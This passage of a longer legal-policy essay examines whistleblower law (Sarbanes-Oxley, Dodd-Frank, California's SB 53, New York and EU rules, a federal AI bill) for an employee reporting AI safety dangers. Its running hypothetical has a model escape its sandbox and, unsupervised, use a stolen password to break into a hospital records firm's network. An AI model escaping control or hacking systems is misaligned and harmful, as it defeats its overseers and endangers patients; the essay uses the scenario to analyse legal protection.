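Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to set up a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to use it anonymously. A warning can then reach the board without passing through the manager, the lawyer or the chief executive. But the act does not require a company to accept complaints about a model's escape from its sandbox, because that is not an accounting matter.

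Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil-services company Halliburton, used its internal complaint channel in 2006 to tell the directors he thought the company was booking revenue too early. He had already told the SEC. His complaint reached Halliburton's general counsel, who told staff to preserve documents because the SEC was looking into "the allegations of Mr. Menendez". His colleagues began to avoid him, and he eventually left. The SEC took no action against Halliburton. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a $30,000 award to Menendez because the company had exposed his identity.

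He won that money under section 806, the act's ban on retaliation by listed companies. An employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided her case 180 days later. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can get her job back, her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She can also sue individual executives, who face only financial liability.

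Section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for informing law enforcement officers about a federal offence. It covers dismissal and applies to private as well as public companies. However, it does not protect a researcher who has told only her manager, and prosecutors have seldom used it against executives.

### Awards, double back pay and the right to contact the SEC

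Dodd-Frank pays people whose original information leads to a successful SEC case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. If an AI developer paid $50 million in penalties for telling investors that its models were securely contained when its staff knew otherwise, a researcher who told the SEC could receive between $5 million and $15 million.

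The SEC chose to encourage employees to report internally first rather than require it, although many companies had wanted a requirement. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an employee who uses her company's reporting system may receive a larger award. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC also treats her as having reported to it on the earlier date, a rule that the Justice Department later copied for its own awards. But an employee who gives her company much longer than that to respond risks a smaller award, because the SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025.

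Dodd-Frank also lets an employee sue for twice her lost pay if her employer retaliates. A researcher who earned $400,000 a year and spent two years out of work could claim $1.6 million, compared with $800,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley.

An SEC rule under Dodd-Frank forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a form it gave to witnesses in internal investigations. The form warned that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without permission from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from reporting, but it considered the wording itself a violation. The SEC's *2017 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2017) mentions several later actions against companies that retaliated or impeded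 reports. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies, so it can apply to an AI developer that has not listed its shares.

### Whom an employee has to tell

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 protects the employees of a listed company's contractors. The plaintiffs, Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which filed reports with the SEC but had no employees. The dissenters worried that a babysitter could now bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a listed company. The majority replied that such cases had hardly ever arisen. After *Lawson*, a researcher at a private firm that tests models for a listed company may have protection, but some lower courts have limited this protection to cases of fraud by the listed company itself against its investors.

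*Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) narrowed Dodd-Frank's protection for whistleblowers. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, and he had told only his employer.

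Companies had complained that Dodd-Frank would draw employees away from internal channels, but the ruling that a company won gave employees a reason to avoid those channels. In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to match the decision, so an employee must now report to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happens to be protected under Dodd-Frank. Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) warned that these changes could encourage people to go to the SEC first. A careful lawyer would probably tell the researcher to send her concern to the SEC and to her manager on the same day. Once she has told the SEC, Dodd-Frank can also protect what she says inside the company.

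| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who told only her manager | Protected | Not protected |
| Employers covered | Listed companies and some of their contractors | Any employer |
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department, within 180 days | Federal court, usually within six years |
| Compensation for lost pay | Single | Double |

Sanford Wadler lost about $3 million in damages because he had reported suspected bribery to his company but not to the SEC. Wadler was the general counsel of Bio-Rad, a listed maker of laboratory equipment, and in 2013 he told its audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. Bio-Rad dismissed him four months later. Its chief executive, Norman Schwartz, produced a critical performance review dated April, but the computer file showed that it had been created in July, after the dismissal. In 2017 a jury awarded Wadler about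 $8 million, and Dodd-Frank's doubling of his back pay took the total to almost $11 million. An appeals court removed the extra money in 2019 because he had not gone to the SEC. It also threw out the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the judge had wrongly told the jury that the anti-bribery statute counted as an SEC rule. Wadler kept the $8 million only because California law also protected him.

### Proving why the company dismissed her

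Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for UBS, a Swiss bank, and SEC rules required him to certify that his published views were his own. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports in favour of their positions. Soon afterwards the supervisor recommended removing him, despite a strong performance review, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. The certification requirement may well have given Murray a reason to complain, but it did not protect him from being dismissed after he did.

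Murray followed the route that section 806 sets out. He complained to the Labor Department and went to court when it failed to decide within 180 days, as Sahajpal notes in a commentary on the case. A jury found for him in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in February 2024. An employee does not have to show that the employer acted out of ill will, as Paul, Weiss, a law firm, explains. This matters because managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone out of spite, and they may remove a troublesome analyst without feeling any.

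A year later the appeals court threw the verdict out again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The appeals court held that his complaint "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). UBS no longer had to pay the jury's $903,300 award or $1.77 million in legal bills. On 24 November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

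Suppose three managers decide to cut the researcher's job, and one of them was annoyed by her memo. Under the trial judge's wording, a jury might find for her because such memos tend to annoy people who decide on redundancies, whereas the appeals court's version requires it to find that her memo helped cause this particular decision. Murray argued that the ruling keeps employees from relying on the usual circumstantial evidence, such as a dismissal soon after a complaint, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). He may be overstating the effect, since jurors can still infer causes from timing. His lawyers also said that eight other federal appeals courts read the phrase differently. The ruling binds federal trial courts in New York but not those in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based.

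Almost 14 years after UBS dismissed Murray, his lawyer said he would keep fighting, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). An employee who studies the case before deciding whether to report would learn that she does not need to prove malice, but that she could win in the Supreme Court and still not be paid.

### How rarely early claimants won

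In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of section 806, made by Labor Department investigators and the administrative judges who heard appeals. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5 per cent of those that reached a judge.

Some of the losing claims must have been weak. The percentages also leave out settlements, and employers have most reason to settle the strong claims. But Moberly partly blamed the officials, who interpreted the act's coverage narrowly. Investigators also often failed to make employers prove that they would have dismissed the person anyway. Dodd-Frank later doubled the original 90-day filing deadline and gave employees a right to a jury trial. In a follow-up ten years after Sarbanes-Oxley, Moberly found that employees still rarely won.

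Retaliation seems to have been common. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of cases where an employee exposed the fraud under their own name, the employee said they had been dismissed, pushed into resigning or given significantly different duties. Most of these employees had taken the matter outside the company. The sample would not include staff whose managers quietly fixed the problem, and they may have fared much better.

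### What money changes

The same study's best-known finding is that employees exposed 17 per cent of its 216 fraud cases, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The employees' share did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley gave them protection, though the sample covers only a couple of years under the act.

Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales attributed much of the difference to the False Claims Act, under which someone who sues over a fraud against the government can keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The government pays for a great deal of American health care, so staff who sue over fraud in that industry can often expect a share. But hospitals differ from other businesses in many ways, so the comparison does not show that awards alone caused the gap.

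*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect by comparing parts of the United States where appeals courts had made awards under the False Claims Act easier or harder to obtain. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract people with nothing to report.

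There is some evidence that Dodd-Frank's awards deter fraud as well as expose it. Before the act, some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against state pension funds, so companies whose shares those funds held already faced paid informants. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared these companies with others and found that, after the act, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the others fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the first group. Such estimates are approximate because nobody can observe fraud that stays hidden. But executives in both groups faced the same federal penalties, so the awards are a more likely cause of the difference than fear of a longer sentence.

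Money may work less well when people already feel obliged to speak. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 people how they would respond to illegal conduct at work under different legal rules, including rewards for reporting, protection for those who reported, and fines for staying silent. Rewards mattered most to people who did not find the conduct especially offensive. For those who did, a small reward could be worse than none, presumably because it made a moral duty seem like a poorly paid job. Many AI safety researchers chose their work because they worry about the dangers of AI, so a modest bounty might do little to make them speak.

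### Whether staff stopped telling their employers

Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, voted against the award rules in 2011, partly because he feared they would undermine companies' own compliance systems. Later SEC figures, which *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) collected from the agency's annual reports, seemed inconsistent with that fear. Among current and former employees who received awards, the share who had first raised their concerns inside the company was over 80 per cent by 2014, about 85 per cent in 2019 and 81 per cent in 2020.

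In 2021 the share of award-winning insiders counted as having reported internally dropped to just over 75 per cent. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) called this perhaps the most notable finding of the year. But only about 65 insiders received awards that year, so the drop of six percentage points represents roughly four people. The SEC had also changed whom it counted. Until 2019 it generally reported on everyone who had received an award since the programme began, but in 2020 and 2021 it reported only on that year's recipients. In most years the figure included people who had said nothing internally because they understood that their managers already knew. The SEC stopped publishing the figure in its report for 2022, without explanation, as Platt complained, and the report for 2025 does not give it either.

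Even the high percentages can't show what companies most wanted to know, because they cover only people who won awards, not everyone who noticed fraud, and there is no equivalent figure from before 2010. They also suggest that internal reporting often failed, since four-fifths of these employees told their companies, or knew that their managers were aware, and still went to the SEC. In fiscal 2019, seven of the eight people who received awards had told the company, according to the SEC's *2019 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2019).

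A broader survey supports the same conclusion. The Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, regularly asked American employees whether they had seen misconduct at work and what they did about it. Among those who had seen misconduct, 63 per cent reported it in 2009, before Dodd-Frank, 65 per cent in 2011 and 63 per cent in 2013. Only a few per cent took their first report outside the company. Complaints of retaliation rose from 12 per cent of those who reported in 2007 to 22 per cent in 2011. The survey covered misconduct of every kind, most of it ineligible for SEC awards, so it could have missed a change among the few people who knew about securities fraud.

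On this evidence, the companies' prediction was probably wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated. Most whistleblowers seem to go to the government after their managers have disappointed them. The *Digital Realty* ruling may have changed that by making internal-only reporting legally risky, but four years later the SEC stopped publishing the figure most useful for checking this.

The odds of an award may also explain why people don't rush to report to the SEC. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives the tips and awards for recent years, and other reports give the number of people paid.

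| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Individual awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,300 | $229 million | 103 |
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 65 |

Part of the growth in tips comes from two people, who sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Everyone else sent roughly 10,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, and the 2025 figure is still more than three times the 4,400 or so tips the SEC received in 2017. Only a small fraction of tipsters receive awards, usually years later. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (2026), though it paid more people over the full year than in either of the previous two. Smoak (2026),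 in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thought the agency was still stingy.

### Companies that receive more internal reports

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines nearly two million reports that employees made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and cheaper major lawsuits. This gives a chief executive reason to doubt that a rise in hotline reports means her company's conduct is getting worse, just as having the most detected drug errors need not have meant that a hospital unit in Amy Edmondson's research gave the worst care.

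The likely explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before a regulator or a plaintiff finds it. But companies that are well run for other reasons may both receive more reports and get into less trouble. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the researchers' finding that companies with weak governance, weak controls or signs of manipulated earnings used their systems less. That fits either explanation, but it also means that staff reported less through these systems at the companies with the most to hide.

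Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* points out that these companies varied a great deal in their use of channels for accounting complaints, though all had the same legal duty to have one. Section 301 could not make staff believe that anyone would listen to reports made through the hotline it required. Most hotline reports concern personnel matters such as harassment, and only a small share concern accounts. An AI developer's hotline might similarly receive many reports but none about its models.

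### Executives' exposure or outside help

Watkins's memo gave Lay notice. He responded by ordering a review, but he gave the job to Enron's usual law firm, which had helped with some of the transactions that worried Watkins. She testified against him at his trial in 2006, and a jury convicted him of fraud, though he died before sentencing and the court vacated the conviction. As in the cases of Donald Blankenship and the executives of Gree USA, the warning was useful to prosecutors but did not change what the executive did in time.

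Sarbanes-Oxley increased executives' criminal exposure and protected their staff at the same time, and no study appears to have separated the two effects. That would require comparing employees whose bosses risked prison with similar employees whose bosses did not, while protection and awards stayed the same. The limited evidence favours money and outside channels. Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley did not increase the share of frauds that employees exposed, whereas larger awards under the False Claims Act brought forward more cases that the government thought worth pursuing. Berger and Lee found that awards reduced fraud, in a comparison where all executives faced the same penalties.

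Awards would probably do little without penalties. An executive fears a paid informant because of what the SEC or a prosecutor might do with the information. The invented executive who ignored a memo when his chance of conviction was 10 per cent might have stopped the test if he had thought its author could earn millions by sending a copy to the government. The outside channel would have raised his chance of being caught, which would have mattered to him because he was personally exposed. Two-thirds of the standalone cases that the SEC brought in fiscal 2026 named at least one individual, according to National Law Review, although those individuals faced civil penalties rather than prison.

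That year the SEC also brought far fewer cases. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports 348 cases, down from 784 in 2023, and $1.095 billion in money ordered, down from $4.9 billion. Awards come out of money collected in earlier cases, so the decline may take a few years to affect them. If it continues, employees will have less reason to expect an award, and executives will have less reason to worry that someone is seeking one.

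### From fraud to danger

Nearly all of this research concerns fraud, which is easier to report than danger. The law defines fraud, documents can often prove it, and the loss can usually be measured in dollars and used to calculate an award. The people committing it know what they are doing, so a tip reveals something they have hidden. A researcher who thinks a model will escape again is making a prediction. Her executive may honestly disagree, and there may be no fine to fund an award.

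Congress has tried awards for one kind of physical danger, serious safety defects in cars. A 2015 law lets the federal car safety regulator pay car company employees who report such defects, again between 10 and 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. The regulator made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had reported faults in Hyundai and Kia engines. It could pay him because car makers must by law report defects promptly, and Hyundai and Kia had paid penalties for failing to. Federal law puts no comparable reporting duty on an AI developer whose model leaves its sandbox.

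Protecting people's income may transfer more easily to AI than awards do. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees complained more often to the federal workplace safety agency about hazards when American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly. Nobody offered these employees a bounty, and their bosses faced no greater risk of prison. Unemployment benefits would mean little to an AI researcher who stands to lose shares worth several years' salary, so a similar policy for her would have to protect the shares too.

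## Whistleblower protection written for AI developers

Protecting the researcher's shares would help her only if the law also protected her report, and most American whistleblower laws cover reports that somebody has broken a rule. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is typical in protecting an employee who tells a manager or a government agency about what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. But a developer whose model escapes its sandbox and harms nobody has probably broken no law, so a memo about the escape may not be protected.

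Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" about risks that were not yet illegal. Sayidali and her co-authors also imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and told a government body that the model was a serious danger to the public. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. A federal statute covers warnings of "substantial and specific" danger only when government employees make them.

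Laws for some older industries already protect workers who report a hazard, even if no one has broken a rule. According to the San Francisco Public Press, federal laws do this for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and California does it for hospital staff.

### Covered employees and catastrophic risks

SB 53's employee provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They apply to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, the legal think tank LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, xAI and OpenAI (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). There are probably more now, because developers keep training larger models.

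Among other things, SB 53 prohibits large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) from misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring their own published safety plans. Because these acts are now illegal, general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports them.

Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can rely on SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks a court might read that definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, so an employee may not know whether she is covered until a judge decides her case.

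The danger she reports must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion. The model must also do one of the following:

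- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report. A risk of hundreds of deaths might not qualify either, if the deaths would occur separately and at different times.

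SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect her if she tells a newspaper, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

### One escape, four reports

Suppose the researcher assesses containment at a large developer in San Francisco. The logs show that the model, while unsupervised, used a stolen password to enter the network of a firm that runs record systems for 30 hospitals. She emails her manager that another such test could shut down all 30 at once and kill more than 50 patients. SB 53 almost certainly protects her. Assessing such risks is her job, an unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list, and her manager is a permitted recipient. Her estimate of the deaths can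 be wrong, provided the logs gave her reasonable cause to believe it.

Suppose instead that the model reached an online retailer, and the worst she can foresee is $40 million in lost sales. SB 53 does not cover a danger of that size, even though her warning is just as accurate and the sandbox flaw is the same. The company doesn't have to report the escape to the state either, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

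She might still get protection by writing a different memo about the retailer. If the company's published safety plan promises to halt testing after any escape, and testing continued, the company has probably broken SB 53 by not following its plan. She or a colleague in any other job could report that. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who wants legal protection has a reason to present a danger as a breach of the rules, and a reader might then mistake the danger for a paperwork problem.

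In the last case, an outside testing company finds the danger to the 30 hospitals, and one of its employees reports it to the developer. SB 53 does not protect him. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that legislators cut protection for such evaluators at the last minute, and that a confidentiality agreement can forbid them to take the matter further. A contractor working at the developer's offices would have to persuade a court that he was really an employee.

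### Reasonable cause, good faith and anonymity

Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. LawAI thinks these updates reassure reporters that someone is taking the report seriously, and help them judge when to go outside the company. The updates also force a manager who does nothing to either admit it or make something up each month.

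An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. But the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. Suppose one odd line in a log makes her honestly suspect that the model is hiding something. She can report it through the channel, but if the company identifies her and dismisses her, she may have no claim under SB 53. LawAI notes that the company is not explicitly barred from trying to identify her, and that a small pool of covered employees makes this easier. The gap therefore affects tentative early warnings, which come when problems are usually easiest to fix.

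If the company retaliates, the burden of proof shifts to it once she shows that her report was a contributing factor, much as under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to the text published by FindLaw, she can also ask a court for temporary relief, such as reinstatement. The judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Reinstatement could help her more than compensation years later, because she could see from inside the company whether anyone had fixed the sandbox.

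The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A successful claimant can recover damages and may also recover her legal fees. But the San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 does not address companies that take back shares from departing employees, as OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit agreements.

### What directors have to be told each quarter

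A large developer must share the disclosures made through its anonymous channel, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a disclosure alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer does not have to share it with that person.

The rule is meant to help the board oversee the company. If Congress made executives criminally liable, it would also help prosecutors, because it puts named people on notice by a known date. Volkswagen could say that no record showed whether Martin Winterkorn read the memo in his weekend post. If a chief executive's board minutes for March listed the researcher's disclosure, she would find it much harder to claim ignorance in May. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, prosecutors would need to show that she knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and the March minutes might be most of their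 proof.

This could give the researcher considerable leverage. If she expects her manager to reduce her memo to "containment anomaly, patched", she can use the channel to send the board her own words. The directors must see the company's response alongside them. A chief executive who closed the open connection on 9 January would have a dated record of a prompt repair, but one who had done nothing would have to explain why to the directors, who can dismiss her. Outside directors have less at stake in a product launch than the chief executive does, and each knows that the others have the same papers.

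However, the rule allows long delays. A disclosure made on 2 January could lawfully reach the directors on 31 March, after the developer had run hundreds more tests in the same sandbox. The rule also covers only the anonymous channel, so an ordinary e-mail to a manager need not reach the directors.

Companies could also weaken the rule by summarizing the disclosures. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note on employers' duties, advises employers to share "summaries" with officers and directors, but the statute requires them to share "the disclosures and responses". The firm was probably abbreviating, but a developer that took the note literally could reduce the researcher's page of detail to "one containment concern, under review". Under a criminal law that required knowledge, officers who received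 only that line would be safer from conviction than if they had received the full page.

Executives could keep damaging information out of the board's papers in other ways. SB 53 requires only that the channel be "reasonable", so a company might have its own lawyers run it, which LawAI thinks could deter people from using it. The exception for accused officers could also help an executive who would rather not know about a danger. If the researcher writes in her second warning that he ignored her first, the company need not send him the second. To make sure he has notice of the danger, she would do better to describe it in one disclosure and his conduct in another.

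Criminal liability would therefore make the quarterly disclosures more powerful and give companies more reason to dilute them. The mental state that prosecutors had to prove would largely determine which effect was stronger. If the crime required actual knowledge, vague board papers would protect everyone on the board. Under a "reason to know" standard, they would protect officers much less, because a careful person who read "one containment concern" would ask what it was. Legislators could also require companies to pass on each report in its original words, removing only what would identify the reporter, and punish anyone who deliberately altered the wording. The present penalty of $10,000 is a weak deterrent, and LawAI doubts that it would persuade a company with revenue of over $500 million to obey any of the whistleblower rules.

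The researcher herself might become warier if personal criminal liability extended beyond executives. To claim SB 53's protection, she has to argue that she was responsible for assessing or managing the risk, which could hurt her if prosecutors later look for the person responsible. Unlike section 387, SB 53 gives no immunity to people who report, so prosecutors could use her disclosure against her.

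All of this reasoning is based on incentives. Developers do not seem to have published the information their directors receive, and no prosecutor has yet had reason to use it.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the wording, a few weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall the details.

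Several early supporters were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify. That overstates the legal test, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but it may be close to how the threshold feels to someone deciding whether to risk her job. The newspaper's comparison table lists people who report before harm occurs as "not protected". This is wrong for catastrophic risks, because SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a danger that has not yet caused harm.

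Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies, and that the developers were worried about their trade secrets. His first point resembles the dissenters' fear of lawsuits by babysitters in *Lawson v. FMR*, for which the majority saw little evidence. SB 53 weakens his second point by protecting disclosures only inside the company and to government, not to the press. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

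The best defence of the narrowing is that a broader bill might not have become law, and so might have protected nobody. Wiener's previous AI bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and advisers and covered any risk of serious harm, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups as opposed unless legislators amended it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law but welcomes the secure channel and the requirement that companies tell staff about their rights.

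The exclusion of outside evaluators is harder to defend. They depend less on the product's success than the developer's staff do, and California is giving them more to do. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed laws that month creating state frameworks to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

### The first year of SB 53

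No lawsuit under section 1107.1 seems to have become public in the section's first year. This is weak evidence of how often employees have used the law, because the internal channel is anonymous, the public cannot use records requests to obtain covered employees' reports to the attorney general, and a company might settle a complaint quietly. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed, but it will not cover warnings that stayed inside companies.

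Staff may also doubt that an outside report would achieve anything. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises such employees, ran the survey, and the respondents may have been unusually worried. California's attorney general has since begun hiring an AI expert. An executive who believes that nobody in government could understand a report has less reason to fear that her staff will send one.

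### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

An early version of New York's RAISE Act banned retaliation and let employees seek a court order against it, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, seems to have dropped these protections. The law firm Wiley Rein's detailed summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes safety plans, incident reports and penalties but no protection for employees.

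New York's AI workers are nevertheless better protected than California's, because the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. The researcher's memo about a danger to a single hospital could therefore qualify. The law also covers many independent contractors. Before going to the government, the researcher must normally try in good faith to tell her employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably fears that her supervisor would destroy evidence. This requirement favours internal reporting more strongly than California's law does.

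On 17 September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can report confidentially through her office's secure website, but their protection against dismissal still comes from the older law. James's statement, quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, asked about technologies "that are violating the law", so a researcher who wants to report a danger that breaks no law might wonder whether the request covered her concern.

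The invitation may still help her inside the company. A guide for companies published on Mondaq warns that internal concerns may now end up with the attorney general, and recommends checking that staff have "meaningful avenues" for raising them internally first. In November James also created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit gives managers more reason to take a possible outside report seriously.

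Crowell & Moring describes Illinois's new law on frontier models, SB 315, as similar to New York's and California's in its rules on incident reports. Independently of that law, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has since January 2025 protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including those who tell only a supervisor. Connecticut also passed AI legislation in 2026, but its general whistleblower statute is narrower. It protects reports of suspected violations to a public body, so it would not cover a researcher who e-mailed only her manager about a danger that broke no law.

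### Reports under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. This protection has applied since August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, had opened a reporting channel before then. The directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It protects internal reports and, in some circumstances, public ones, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

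Like California's general law, the directive covers reports of legal breaches but not of dangers that break no law. This matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep those models adequately secure. A sandbox that leaks repeatedly may well breach those duties, so an employee can report it as a breach without having to show that it threatens a minimum number of lives.

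Ganz and Koch suggest that some insiders may send their reports to Brussels if no American office has the expertise. A researcher in San Francisco could do this, but the directive probably wouldn't stop her American employer from dismissing her for it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and reportable violations would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. If an executive ignored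 a researcher's memo about such a danger, the researcher could therefore report both the danger and the failure to respond.

The bill would protect an employee who reported a concern to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor with authority to act. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) adds that she would need only a reasonable belief in what she reported, and that her employer could not force her claim into private arbitration. If she won, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill offers no cash awards for reporting.

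| Law | Danger that breaks no law | Contractors | Must directors hear of reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks, and only for covered employees | Not protected | Yes, quarterly, at large developers |
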